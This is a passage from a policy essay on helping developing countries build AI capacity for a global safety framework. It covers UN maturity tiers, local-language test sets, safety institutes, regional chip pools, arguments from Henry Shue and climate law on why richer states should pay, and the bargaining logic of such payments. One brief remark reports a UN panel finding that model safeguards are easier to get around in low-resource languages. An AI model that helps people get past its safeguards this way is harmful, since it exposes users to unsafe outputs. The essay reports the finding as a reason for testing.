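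The separation is not complete, though. An official who has never worked with a model may not know what to ask its seller, and an engineer who has adapted one has a better idea of how it fails. Users matter too, since the nurses will see most of the bad answers before any regulator does. The Secretary-General's report goes further, arguing that a basic level of technical capability lets a country take part effectively in setting international norms. That seems right if "basic" means being able to run, adapt and test an existing model, but it is a much less persuasive reason for every country to build a large one.

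Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the UN AI panel's brief describes three routes: a country can use existing systems, run or adapt openly available models, or build its own. The panel thinks the choice should depend on the problem, the resources and national priorities. In September, one of its members likewise argued that African countries should identify their communities' problems before deciding what data, infrastructure and technology to acquire (Whitehead, *UN AI Panel Member*, 2026).

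### Five tiers, and the step from the lowest

The Secretary-General's report sorts countries into five tiers of "AI maturity":

- **Tier 0, AI nascent.** Most countries have no strategy. Electricity and connections are unreliable, structured data is scarce, and few people in government or business know much about AI.
- **Tier 1, AI experimenters.** A strategy is usually in place, universities or government bodies have some basic compute, and ministries are piloting AI in areas such as health and farming.
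- **Tier 2, AI ready.** The country has a national data centre or a mid-sized computing cluster, is carrying out its strategy, and has some start-ups.
- **Tier 3, AI-enabled.** Public bodies and firms use AI widely, with stable power, skilled workers and working rules for data.
- **Tier 4, AI developers.** The country trains large general-purpose models and does leading research.

Minimum capacity is what a country needs to leave tier 0. For the health ministry's project, for example, the government would first write an AI or digital strategy with phases, and choose an office that could get the health, finance and telecommunications ministries to cooperate. It would also set up a national AI centre to assess what each sector needs, look after shared equipment, lead training and represent the country in talks on standards.

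The centre would then work on compute, data, skills and models together. For compute, it might keep a small server in the country for sensitive health data and rent the rest from a cloud provider. The report recommends this mix for the lowest tiers because it costs less at the start and because returns in those tiers are often too low to attract private investors. For data, the centre would gather real questions from nurses along with the national treatment guidelines. For skills, it would train a few engineers, a larger number of officials and the nurses themselves. For the model, it would reuse an existing one that had already been trained. If a pilot in a few districts went well, the country would look much like the report's description of tier 1, though its regulations might still be somewhat fragmented.

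The report suggests that $1 billion to $3 billion in a proposed global fund could start a group of countries on this path over two to four years. Among forty countries, that would average $25 million to $75 million each. This would pay for a centre, training and a pilot, but it would cover little of the cost of a national electricity grid, and unreliable power is one of the things keeping a country in tier 0.

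The report expects minimum capacity to be similar in scale across countries, at least in the early stages. This is plausible for a strategy or a small server but hard to believe for skills and data, because Tuvalu has about ten thousand people while the Democratic Republic of the Congo has over a hundred million, who speak more than 200 languages.

A bigger problem for a safety bargain is that the four domains (computing, data, skills and the reuse of models) leave out testing. According to the report, minimum capacity should help regulators write better rules and support safe experimentation, but a country could reach tier 1 with several pilots running and no one able to examine them independently. Countries reach the higher tiers mostly through larger computers and more advanced development. A country that stayed at tier 1 in compute but became very good at testing foreign models would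 contribute a lot to a global framework but get little credit for it under the tiers. If richer states pay for minimum capacity as their part of a safety agreement, they and the recipients should add testing and incident reporting to the list of domains.

### What language does to performance

The panel's July finding concerned unsafe outputs in languages other than English. Its brief adds that models perform substantially worse in many underrepresented languages. Boechat reports a considerable gap between many African languages and English or French. The panel advises governments to test models in local languages and dialects before public services use them. The brief also finds that people can get around a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little digital text.

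Language seems to affect whether people use AI at all. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower use in countries where the main languages have little training data, such as Malawi and Laos, even after adjusting for income per person and internet access. Other differences, such as schooling or electricity supply, could explain part of this. There is also some evidence that use rises when models handle a language better. In early 2026 AI use grew most in South Korea, Thailand and Japan, and Microsoft attributes the faster growth in Asia partly to models' improvement in Asian languages.

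In those countries the improvement came from developers making their models better, without any programme of help. That is encouraging for Japanese speakers, who are a rich market and have published an enormous amount of text. Chichewa speakers in Malawi have neither advantage, so they would probably wait much longer for a company in California to decide that serving them is worthwhile.

Some developing countries have started to work on this together. Morocco and India agreed in August to set up a joint commission on languages and digital technologies, as Whitehead (2026) reports in *Morocco and India Form Joint Commission on Language AI*. Its immediate aim is to bring Moroccan Arabic (Darija) and Amazigh into public services. In September, Morocco's digital ministry and the French company Mistral AI announced two tools that recognise Arabic dialects, including Darija. These are only announcements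 so far, and Moroccan officials would still need a good test to find out whether the tools understand speakers such as an elderly farmer in the Rif.

### Comparing the forms of help

The Secretary-General's report concedes that funders and governments have no shared understanding of which measures close gaps in AI capacity. Much of what they count is activity, such as people trained, institutions enrolled or pilots launched. So any ranking of the options below rests only partly on measured results and partly on reasoning about how each one works.

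**Training officials** is probably the most popular form of help and one of the easiest to count. Morocco's national plan aims to train and certify 200,000 people by 2030, but reaching that target would not show that any ministry had bought a safer system. Better evidence would be a contract that an official rewrote, or a product she refused, after taking a course. Training does seem to help people who work with AI directly. The panel found in its July report that AI tools in health and farming are more effective when workers know how to use them and developers have adapted them to local conditions.

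The costs of training also continue after the course ends, because AI changes so fast that year-old material may describe systems nobody uses any more. The Secretary-General's report therefore treats training as an ongoing investment. Some graduates also move abroad. The report suggests incentives for them to stay and ways for experts abroad to contribute, but a donor who pays to train forty engineers may find three years later that half of them work in Dubai or London.

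**Local-language test sets** are the form of help most directly linked to safety. To make one for the nurses' service, the ministry would collect several hundred real questions and have native speakers write them in the dialects that nurses use. Doctors would agree on acceptable answers. Testers would then put the questions to a model, grade its answers, and repeat the test in English or French to see how much worse the model performs in the local language.

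The main expense is the time of the speakers and doctors, since running a few hundred questions takes little compute. With 500 questions, a score of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, which is precise enough to expose a serious weakness. But a test of that size can miss rare dangers. If the model gave no dangerous answers to 500 questions, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A service that handled 1,000 questions a day might then give six dangerous answers daily. To rule out a rate above one in ten thousand, the ministry would need about 30,000 answers with no dangerous ones among them, so it also has to monitor the service after launch.

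A test set stays useful when the next model comes out. Xinhua reports that the panel considers data and its governance the most reusable layer of AI capacity and the one where investment is scarcest. On that evidence, extra money for data would probably do more good than the same money added to better-funded layers. But the ministry must keep some questions secret, or developers may end up training on them. A test set can also only reveal a fault, and repairing it takes a willing developer or a model that the country can change itself.

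**A national safety institute** could run such tests regularly, check incidents and advise on contracts. Kenya's membership of the international measurement network shows that a developing country can join this work, but not how much testing Kenya does. Most of an institute's cost is salaries, which have to compete with those at AI companies. An institute also needs powers. The OECD figures suggest that governments find it easier to create a body than to make ministries assess a system before they use it.

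The UN's path out of tier 0 calls for a national AI centre, whose job is to get AI adopted. A poor country might sensibly ask the same staff to do the testing, but the centre's managers would then have a reason to pass their own projects. A small separate team that reported to an auditor or a parliament would cost little more and would be easier to trust.

For very small states, even that may be too much. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) records proposals for regional training hubs, toolkits designed for small states, and an "AI commons" that would pool infrastructure across borders. Kenya and Tanzania, for example, could share a Kiswahili test set, and a dozen Caribbean governments could share an institute. A wider network of capacity-building centres has also begun to form, and 14 countries had nominated institutions to it by the time of India's AI summit in early 2026,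 according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. This is again only a count of members, and it is not yet clear what they can do for one another.

**Regional chip pools** attracted much attention at Bridgetown. Several countries would pay for a shared set of graphics processors and divide the computing time among their researchers and ministries. A pool spreads the cost of equipment, electricity and technicians, and keeps the chips busier than a single small country could. It also reduces dependence on a foreign cloud company, though members then depend on whichever country hosts the machines.

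Still, a shared compute pool is a poor first purchase for a tier 0 country. All members would pay, but those with more engineers would use most of the hours. A ministry without curated data or anyone to adapt a model has little to run, and it can rent the small amount of compute it needs for testing. Pools make more sense for tier 1 and 2 countries that already have projects waiting for compute. A pool's success would be better measured by the services it produces than by hours of use, though hours would be easy to publish. Pools could also be misused, as could freely shared models.

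**Adapted open-weight models** have the best evidence of the five for delivering benefits. Engineers take a published model, train it further on local text and run it on rented chips. According to Xinhua, the panel found that teams can do this successfully at modest cost if they have carefully selected local data. The brief also reports documented benefits from AI designed for specific tasks in health and farming. This is evidence of results rather than just activity, but it covers narrow tools in two fields, so it may not apply to a general assistant for the whole civil service.

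At the United Nations' *High-Level Strategic Roundtable on Open-Source AI Models* (2026), a speaker for Morocco said that an open model will have no lasting effect unless the country also has trusted data, compute, skills, governance and an institution that takes ownership of the model. A model adapted through further training also needs its own safety tests, because the training can change how it behaves.

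The panel somewhat overstates its case when it suggests that adapting smaller models lets countries avoid many of AI's risks. A country that runs only a small crop-disease model has no frontier system of its own that could fail, but it still faces fraud and cyberattacks by people elsewhere who use frontier models. A narrow tool also cannot replace a model that writes software for an entire ministry. The panel itself wants effective guardrails on frontier models before and during their use, so richer states keep their safety duties even when other countries adapt smaller models.

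A tier 0 country that wants to take part in a safety framework would probably do best to start with a small team, a test set for one real service and rented compute, then adapt a model if the tests show that existing ones fall short. Shared chips can come later. The Tony Blair Institute's *Delivering AI Impact* gives partly similar advice, warning governments against pilots with no path to wider use and strategies not tied to budgets. It also advises against regulating technologies that nobody has deployed yet. That advice fits badly with testing before release, though the institute favours early, proportionate regulation.

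There is reason to fund test sets even in a country where two-thirds of people are offline, because AI can still harm them. A government can use AI to decide an offline citizen's welfare claim, and a fraudster can phone her with a cloned voice. Internet access matters much more for whether she benefits from AI than for whether it can harm her.

None of this help would make compute or ownership much less concentrated. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, objects that the UN describes concentrated power over AI but avoids structural reform. His criticism is fair if the aim is equality between countries, because the gap between them can keep growing even if every country has a minimum level of capacity. That minimum is still worth having for safety, since Malawi does not need to match American computing power to find out that a model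 gives bad medical advice in Chichewa.

### Is "developing countries" too coarse a group?

India and Guinea are both developing countries, and both have nominated institutions to the new capacity-building network, but a package designed for the average of the two would suit neither. India has large computing hubs and could teach other countries about multilingual AI. Internet use also varies with national income. In the World Bank's 2025 figures, it is 54 percent in lower-middle-income countries, twice the level in low-income ones.

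Grouping countries by region can also leave out vulnerable states. According to the Secretary-General's report, even if a planned African AI fund covered all 54 African countries, recent funding announcements might still miss 48 vulnerable states in other regions. National averages also hide gaps between urban and rural areas. Worldwide, 82 percent of people in towns and cities use the internet, compared with 63 percent in the countryside.

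The tiers are an improvement because they sort countries by what they can do with AI, but a single tier still combines abilities that may not go together. The right grouping depends on the kind of help. The need for basic digital skills is greatest in low-income countries, while nearly every country outside the United States and China is short of frontier compute. Test sets should be organized by language, which may cross several borders or be spoken in only one province.

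The label "developing countries" is politically useful because governments that differ greatly in AI capacity can still share an interest in having a say over the rules, and they have more influence when they negotiate as a bloc. But it is a poor guide to which countries should get servers. The World Bank classes Barbados as a high-income country, for example, so a fund that went by income alone would exclude it even if no one there could test a model.

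## Why might fairness require richer states to pay?

A fund that set contributions by income alone might even require Barbados to pay to help other countries. Whether that would be fair depends on why anyone owes the money. In *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), the philosopher Henry Shue gave three reasons for dividing the costs of protecting the ozone layer and the climate unequally. Those who caused the damage should bear more of the burden, those with more money should contribute more, and people who lack the essentials of a decent life should not have to contribute unless they are guaranteed those essentials. Shue argued that in practice all three reasons lead to the conclusion that wealthy industrialised states should bear the costs, at least initially.

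In AI, the arguments for requiring states to pay apply to different states. Norway is rich but has no leading frontier developer, while China has several and is much poorer per person. Whether either owes Malawi anything depends on which argument one accepts.

### Those who create a risk should bear its costs

Shue begins with the rule that parents teach their children, to clean up their own mess. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

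1. A party that imposes costs on others without their consent should bear those costs.
2. Frontier developers, and the states that host them, create risks that developing countries have to spend money guarding against.
3. So developers and host states should pay for those precautions.

The first premise is hard to reject. Shue points out that if I break something and expect you to clean it up, I am treating you as my servant. He also distinguishes responsibility from punishment. It would be unfair to punish early factory owners for effects of carbon dioxide that nobody could have foreseen, but fair to hold them responsible for the damage. This distinction matters less for AI developers, because they are releasing models while scientists warn about the risks.

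The second premise is weaker. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but several parties often share responsibility for AI harm. If a fraudster in Accra clones a voice with an American model, he is mainly to blame, and the developer's share of the blame depends on how easily it could have prevented the misuse. Consent also varies, since a ministry that buys a chatbot has accepted some risk, while the pensioner whom the fraudster phones has not. The argument therefore supports richer states paying for part of a country's precautions, particularly against risks it did not accept, but probably not for all of them.

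### Those who gain most should share

Shue does not treat gain as a separate ground for payment. In his paper it is part of what makes the mess unfair, because rich countries kept most of the benefits of industry while everyone suffered the damage. But many people who write about AI do rely on gain by itself:

1. Those who gain most from a joint product should share the gains with others who helped to make it.
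2. AI companies and their home countries receive most of the gains, though people in many countries contribute labour, data and materials.
3. So the companies and their home countries owe those people a share.

*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) supports the second premise by arguing that AI's value may depend on workers, users, public research, energy and natural resources in many jurisdictions, so the country that taxes a leading firm may not have the only legitimate claim on its profits. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, adds in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that these countries risk depending on foreign systems trained on their own national data.

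A mine that sold its cobalt at the market price has arguably already received what it was owed. That argument is weak for a writer whose text a company took without asking. But the obvious remedy for the writer is a licence fee, and for an underpaid data worker it is higher wages, and a donor provides neither by giving their government a computing centre.

Shue also considered the objection that poor countries had benefited from industrialisation too. He answered that they had mostly paid for those benefits, often by going into debt. This answer is less convincing for AI, because open-weight models are often free. Poor countries might also gain considerably from AI in future. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters story, cites an IMF estimate that AI could add about 4 percent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years under the right conditions.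 According to the World Bank, though, countries must first close gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills, and free models do little to close them.

### Those most able to pay should pay more

This argument requires no blame at all:

1. When several parties have to contribute to a common task, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most.
2. Making AI safe is a common task, and richer states have the most resources.
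3. So richer states should contribute more than poorer ones.

Shue uses an example to show why equal rates can be unfair. Three parties earn $9,000, $3,000 and $900 a year, and the poorest needs $750 to survive. If each contributes a third, the richest has $6,000 left and the next has $2,000, but the poorest has $600 and cannot survive. An equal fee would be even harsher on the poorest. Suppose every state had to run an AI incident team at $2 million a year. France could easily afford it, but in a country where a nurse earns $4,000 a year, the same money would employ 500 nurses.

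The usual objection to progressive payments is that they discourage people from producing more. Shue replies that people need some incentive to produce but not an unlimited one, and that how much they need is a question of fact. A company seems very unlikely to abandon a frontier model because its home state paid a share of the $1 billion to $3 billion that the UN has suggested for a first fund.

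It is harder to show that richer states "have to contribute". States have not yet agreed on an AI framework, so they have no shared costs, and a principle for dividing costs does not prove that there are any to divide. Norwegians might also ask why they should pay for risks that companies take in California. If ability to pay were the only test, a careful rich state would subsidise a careless one. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes a similar dispute over nuclear accidents, in which states with little or no nuclear industry questioned whether they should be liable for larger and riskier plants elsewhere.

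Philosophers also disagree about whether duties of this kind cross borders. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice*, John Rawls started the modern debate partly by not condemning international inequality, and many of his early critics then used his own principles to condemn it. Shue doubts that borders have the overriding moral importance needed to rule out such duties.

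### Common but differentiated responsibilities

The phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities" comes from Principle 7 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). States agreed to cooperate to protect the earth's ecosystem, and developed countries acknowledged a particular responsibility because of the pressures they placed on the environment and the technology and money they had. The United States agreed with a reservation. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development, it rejected any interpretation that would mean it accepted international obligations or liabilities, or that developing countries had fewer responsibilities.

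The principle's legal force is still in dispute. *Untangling the Gordian knot* (Rajamani, 2026) examines the International Court of Justice's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The judges decided that a state's past emissions, current emissions and present capabilities all matter in dividing the burden. This was significant because some states had spent decades keeping historical responsibility out of the climate treaties. But the judges also held that the principle creates no new obligations and only helps in interpreting treaties and customary rules about the environment. A developing country therefore could not rely on it in court to demand money for AI safety. Negotiators would have to write it into an AI agreement.

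Several people have proposed something like that. Trisha Ray of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, wrote a report on AI and climate change that drew on a 2021 roundtable. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, one of her three recommendations was an overhauled version of the principle. Her report dealt with emissions from AI computing, a narrower subject than AI safety. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) cites the principle in arguing that states' obligations should reflect their capacity.

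The Global Digital Justice Forum made the most direct proposal in May 2026. In *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a written submission to the UN, the coalition asked governments to recognise the principle as "a ground norm for international AI governance". It repeated the demand in its July statement with the Global South Alliance, which CIPESA (2026), an African digital policy organisation, republished in full. The two coalitions want global commitments to fund locally led AI infrastructure and models in the South because, they argue, trade, tax and intellectual property rules transfer wealth from South to North. If they are right, that is a good reason to change those rules, but it is little help in deciding how to divide the cost of testing frontier models.

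Governments have been more cautious. The G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, spoke at the Geneva dialogue through Uruguay, and its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) does not mention the principle. The bloc asked for capacity-building as "a permanent pillar of international cooperation" and for voluntary financing. Creditors do not normally ask for voluntary repayment, so the bloc was requesting help rather than claiming a debt. It may have thought that voluntary money was all it could get. Demanding payment from the states that contribute most to AI risk would also have been awkward, because China is one of them.

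### Where the climate comparison breaks down

Carbon dioxide from Victorian factories is still warming the planet. According to figures from the UN's climate panel, which the court used and Rajamani cites, developed countries produced 57 percent of cumulative emissions from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, while the least developed countries produced 0.4 percent. With AI, there is no comparable accumulated harm to divide responsibility for, because a model that its developer retired in 2023 does little harm today.

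That weakens Shue's backward-looking argument about the climate. But he contrasts that argument with the polluter pays principle, under which polluters cover the costs of their pollution from now on. The OECD's rich members adopted that rule for relations among themselves in 1974, and Principle 16 of the Rio Declaration contains a version of it. The principle fits AI better because it doesn't depend on history. But it would also let the leading companies keep the advantage they have gained, and the Southern coalitions would be unlikely to accept that as full justice.

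Another difference is that private firms produce nearly all frontier models, so an American taxpayer might reasonably say that OpenAI should be responsible for its own risks. But private firms also burned much of the coal, and governments still accepted duties because they could regulate and tax those firms. In Principle 2 of the Rio Declaration, states accepted responsibility for ensuring that activities under their jurisdiction or control do not damage other countries' environments. A host state could pay and then recover the money from the company. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* explains that nuclear liability treaties make the reactor's operator responsible. With AI, it is less obvious whether the "operator" is the developer, the business that deploys the model or the person using it.

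The worst harms from AI may never happen, and nobody can calculate compensation for a future catastrophe, but precautions cost money now. If Malawi has to hire testers because foreign models give bad medical advice in Chichewa, it pays their salaries whether or not a patient is ever harmed. Limiting compensation to the cost of such precautions avoids guesswork about disasters, but produces a much smaller bill than a climate-style calculation of past damage would.

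### Which states owe?

The climate convention of 1992 listed the developed countries in an annex and treated all others as developing. Countries classified themselves, and Rajamani notes that the climate treaties contain no specific criteria for the categories. The International Court of Justice described a spectrum, with developed countries at one end, the least developed at the other, and many states that have grown richer since 1992 in between. Judge Xue Hanqin counted 110 developing states in the middle group and objected that no treaty supports this category. If AI negotiators copied the old lists, Saudi Arabia and Qatar would count as developing countries.

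| State | Creates frontier AI risk? | Gains from AI? | Able to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | More than any other | Yes, mainly through its companies | Yes |
| China | Second to the United States | Yes | Yes in total, less so per person |
| India | Little so far | Some, through its technology industry | Not by income per person |
| Gulf states | Little so far, though they host data centres | Yes, as users and investors | Yes |
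| Norway | Very little | Yes, partly through its sovereign wealth fund | Yes |

China is the hardest state to leave out because, as the second-largest producer of notable models, it creates much of the risk, whether or not it calls itself developed. María Fernanda Espinosa, a former president of the UN General Assembly, takes a friendlier approach in *China Daily*. *联大前主席：中国降低人工智能门槛利好发展中国家* (2026) summarises her argument that China has risen from low to upper-middle income, that its open-weight models make it cheaper for other countries to start using AI, and that it can contribute through its own capacity-building plan and cooperation among developing countries. This would let China pay without accepting the label "developed". But although giving away a model shares its benefits, it does not cover the cost of guarding against its misuse.

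India has a large economy, but over 1.4 billion people share it. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) describes how India pressed hard for common but differentiated responsibilities in the 2015 Paris climate agreement. At the 2025 AI summit in Paris, its prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for wider access to AI where compute, talent, data and money are scarcest, according to Uribe Terán (2025) in *The AI Race*. It would be unfair to ask India to pay a large amount now, since many of its people are still poor. India could contribute expertise, and it would owe more if Indian companies began building frontier models.

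The Gulf states can clearly afford to pay, although they belong to the G77. Their share of the risk is harder to work out. If an American company trained a model in an Abu Dhabi data centre, the United States would have authority over the company and the United Arab Emirates over the building. Either country could stop the training, so both should probably pay.

The simplest approach would be to divide the bill in two. States that host frontier developers would pay for the testing and incident response that those developers make necessary, in proportion to their share of the industry. All states above some level of income per person would pay towards basic skills and compute. China and the United States would owe most of the first part, while Norway, Japan and the Gulf states would be major contributors to the second. Barbados could be exempt from both because it has no frontier industry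 and, as a small island that needs help itself, has a good case for an exception to the income rule.

The United States, which owes the largest share, may refuse to pay. Dunya News reports that President Trump has called concerns about AI risk a "hoax". If the United States paid nothing, Norway could fairly say that it had paid its own share, but Malawi would still be short of money for its testers.

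### Is it just aid?

A health minister in a poor country could object to all of this on the grounds that aid budgets are limited and the money should go where it does the most good. An extra dollar will often do more good if spent on vaccines or primary schools than on AI, so AI help should have to compete with them for funding and should often lose.

Shue's guaranteed minimum gives the minister some support. He compares a rich state that wants environmental cooperation from a poor one to a homeowner who wants a starving man to stop looking for food and help mend a leaking roof. The starving man could reasonably ask for food first. By the same reasoning, a poor country could make clinics a condition of joining an AI framework, and a richer state that offered only graphics processors would not have met its obligation. This challenges the assumption that the fair return for cooperation on AI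 has to be AI capacity.

The roof comparison fits AI less well than ozone, because developing countries are asking for this help themselves. The G77 describes AI as "first and foremost, a development issue". More importantly, money that a state owes for creating a risk is not aid, so it should not come out of the state's aid budget, just as a driver who dents a neighbour's car should not pay for the repair by cutting his donations to a food bank.

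That reply covers less than supporters of AI help might want. It applies to the test sets and incident teams that a country needs because of foreign models or an agreement's rules, but not to a regional chip pool or a chatbot for farmers. Those are ordinary development projects and should compete with clinics for funding. The competition would be tough, since the Global Digital Justice Forum itself describes a crisis in public finance for development. A donor under pressure could cut a vaccine programme, use the savings to fund an incident team and claim to have paid its debt, so recipients would need to check that the money was additional to existing aid.

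### Rules made without the people who must follow them

Even if richer states paid every cost, developing countries might still have a complaint about how the rules came about:

1. Nobody should carry the cost of rules they had no part in making.
2. A few states and companies write most AI rules, and developing countries bear some of the costs.
3. So developing countries should either take part in making the rules or be free of those costs.

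This is a claim about procedure, not about who ends up with the money. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) warns that looking only at procedure would miss how AI's benefits and burdens are divided among states.

In September 2026 the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing nations should not simply receive norms they had too little part in creating. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) says that technologically leading countries dominate standard-setting, and warns that this could further fragment AI governance. Developing countries are already interested in AI. Bangladesh's foreign minister, who chaired the UN debate, said that 128 delegations raised the subject that year, up from five delegations four years earlier.

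Trade can subject countries to rules they did not write. A Kenyan company that wants to sell a credit-scoring system to a European bank has to meet European requirements, though Kenya has no vote on them. Trade agreements can also limit what a government may do at home. Under the CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact whose members include Vietnam and Peru, governments generally may not demand a foreign company's source code as a condition of letting it sell mass-market software. That rule could hinder a regulator who wanted to inspect an AI product.

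The Global Digital Justice Forum goes further and says that powerful countries have "arm-twisted" developing ones into extractive digital trade deals. It names no particular deal in its submission, so the charge is hard to assess. Vietnam and Peru negotiated and signed the CPTPP, but a government that fears losing a major export market may sign a clause it dislikes, and consent given for that reason counts for less than a free choice.

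Governments addressed part of this problem at Rio, acknowledging in Principle 11 that some countries' environmental standards may be inappropriate for others, especially developing countries, and impose unwarranted costs on them. Principle 12 discourages unilateral action against environmental problems outside the importing country's jurisdiction. Macron's idea of making market access depend on the principles of the Paris Call would be hard to reconcile with a similar rule for AI, at least where it governed how companies behave abroad. That objection would not apply if France only set safety requirements for products sold in France. Barbados claims the right to set such requirements for its own market when Mottley demands an off switch. But France has more bargaining power, because a company will redesign its product to keep the European market but may leave the Barbadian one.

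The premise that nobody should be burdened by rules they didn't make is too strong, because a state that had no say when others banned trade in stolen frontier models should still not buy one. Taking part also does not have to mean having a veto, and equal votes for states would be unfair in another way, since Tuvalu would count for as much as India. The argument does support giving states a real chance to propose rules, object to them and change them before they take effect.

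Money cannot make up for being denied a chance to help shape the rules. Shue assumes that people are entitled to equal dignity and respect even where wealth is unequal. A country that receives money along with a finished set of rules has been compensated without being consulted. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* lists technological self-determination, alongside economic growth, as a motive for sharing AI's benefits. A donor that pays for a country's servers can still deny it that self-determination by deciding how the servers may be used.

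A state that has a seat but no money to use it is not much better off than a state without a seat. Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, but in April the G77 and China had asked for travel support so that developing countries could attend. A small state might need a plane ticket, a lawyer who has read the draft and an engineer who has tested a model before its delegate could propose a better rule.

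## When is it in states' own interest to accept the bargain?

A government may gain by paying even if it rejects every moral reason to do so. Suppose a developing country is deciding whether to join an AI safety agreement. Following the rules would cost it $10 million a year in inspectors, testers and lost business. Membership would bring it benefits worth $6 million a year, for instance through early warnings about dangerous models. It would lose $4 million a year by joining, so it will stay out unless somebody offers it more than that.

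Suppose joining would cost a developing country 4 more than it would gain, while its absence costs the richer states 7 together, perhaps because a company could train a risky model there with nobody checking. If the richer states pay the country 5 to join, it ends up 1 better off than if it had stayed out, and they end up 2 better off. Any payment between 4 and 7 leaves both sides better off, and they settle the amount by bargaining. In general, such a payment exists when L > C − B, where L is what the country's absence costs the others, C is what joining costs the country, and B is what joining brings it.

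L includes only harm that the country's membership would prevent. If the country takes the 5 but has nobody to enforce the rules, the richer states lose 12. Even selfish richer states therefore have a reason to care about capacity, and sometimes to give help instead of cash. Suppose they could supply a testing team for 2 that the country would have to spend 4 to build. Joining would then cost the country 6 and bring it benefits of 6, so a small extra payment would be enough to make joining worthwhile. The richer states would spend a little over 2 instead of more than 4.

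This arithmetic doesn't account for need. A very poor country that expected to gain 11 from membership would join without any help, so richer states would have no self-interested reason to offer it any. Governments can see this, so one that is keen to join may pretend to be reluctant.

Now suppose the country has no large data centres, and the richer states lose only 2 if it stays out. It still needs more than 4 to join, so paying for its help is no longer in their own interest, though they might still have moral reasons to pay. The 2 also leaves out most of the harm to the country's own people, such as bad medical advice in Chichewa.

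Lighter duties could make the deal possible. A country with no large data centres doesn't need inspectors for them, so joining might cost it 7 instead of 10. It would then lose only 1 by joining, and any payment between 1 and 2 would leave both sides better off.

### Why payers wait for one another

So far the richer states have been treated as a single actor. Suppose there are ten of them, and each loses 0.7 of the total 7 if the country stays out. The country will join if it is paid 5. No state would pay 5 alone to avoid losing 0.7. If all ten paid 0.5, each would gain 0.2, but a state that paid nothing while the other nine covered the bill would gain 0.7. So each state waits for the others to pay, and the country stays out.

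The economist Scott Barrett (1999) compares problems of this kind to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players who each follow their own interest end up with a poor result for the group. The ten payers are in a slightly better position than the prisoners. Eight of them could pay 0.625 each and still gain, but seven could not, because their combined benefit of 4.9 (7 × 0.7) would be less than the total cost of 5. If the deal took effect only once eight states had signed, and exactly eight had, any state that withdrew would save 0.625 and lose 0.7. Starting a fund only when enough donors have committed can therefore make waiting less attractive, although the ten would still argue about which two could benefit without paying.

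Unequal stakes can also make the bargain worth accepting. If the United States alone stood to lose 5 of the 7, it would gain by paying 4.5 itself, even if no other state paid anything. But a government acts on the loss it expects, and a president who calls concerns about AI risk a hoax probably expects a loss close to zero.

### Best effort and weakest link

How much a country's absence harms others depends on which part of AI safety is at stake. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low, round island where each family builds the sea wall along its own stretch of coast. The island floods if any stretch is too low, so protection depends on the weakest link. Missile defence can work the other way, because one battery that shoots down the missile protects everyone, even if the others miss. Barrett, in *Why cooperate?*, sorts global problems along similar lines. One state or a small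 group can supply a best-effort good, while a weakest-link good depends on the states that contribute the least. He adds aggregate efforts, which depend on what all states do in total.

Suppose three countries make efforts of 9, 5 and 1. The best effort is 9, the weakest is 1 and the total is 15. If help raises the last country's effort from 1 to 3, the weakest effort triples and the total rises to 17, but the best effort is still 9. So the same help can be very valuable to the other two countries or worth nothing to them, depending on which of these measures determines the outcome.

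| Part of AI safety | Depends mostly on | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a method that makes models reliably honest | Best effort | One successful team can publish the method for everyone |
| Testing a closed model for dangerous abilities | Best effort | One thorough test is enough if the testers share the result |
| Preventing unsupervised training of dangerous models | Weakest link | A developer can go to the most lenient country with enough chips |
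| Keeping a closed model away from thieves | Weakest link | Thieves need only one badly guarded copy |
| Noticing failures in many languages and settings | Total effort | Each extra team sees failures that others miss |

On this account, richer states have little selfish reason to pay Malawi to join the search for a way to make models honest. If a laboratory in London finds one, Malawi can use it anyway. But the categories overlap. A published method protects people only if developers adopt it, so a best effort in research can still leave a weakest-link problem among the companies that ignore the method.

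Some writers treat all of AI governance as a weakest-link problem. Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman wrote in 2023 that it is "only as good as the worst governed country, company, or technology", a line that *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* uses as its epigraph. This seems too strong for the training of frontier models. Tuvalu could have no AI law and still not be the weakest link, because nobody can train a frontier model there. The weakest link is the most lenient country among those with enough chips, and it could easily be a rich one.

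### When models and data centres spread

The list of such places is not fixed. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that running an advanced model takes far less compute than creating one, so many more people can use a model than could have built it. According to GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), most of the world could use free, downloadable models close to the frontier by early 2025. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the frontier.

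The spread of open-weight models can increase harm without increasing how much of it one more member of an agreement would prevent, so it does not by itself give richer states a reason to pay every country to join. If Ghana joined and policed its fraudsters well, fraudsters in every other country could still use the same model. The best chance to prevent that harm is before release, in the developer's home state. Richer states may therefore gain more from China's cooperation on open-weight releases than from that of fifty countries where people download the models.

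Data centres, by contrast, cannot be downloaded, and the host government can inspect or close them. When a company builds a large one, the harm from the host country's absence may jump from 2 to 7.

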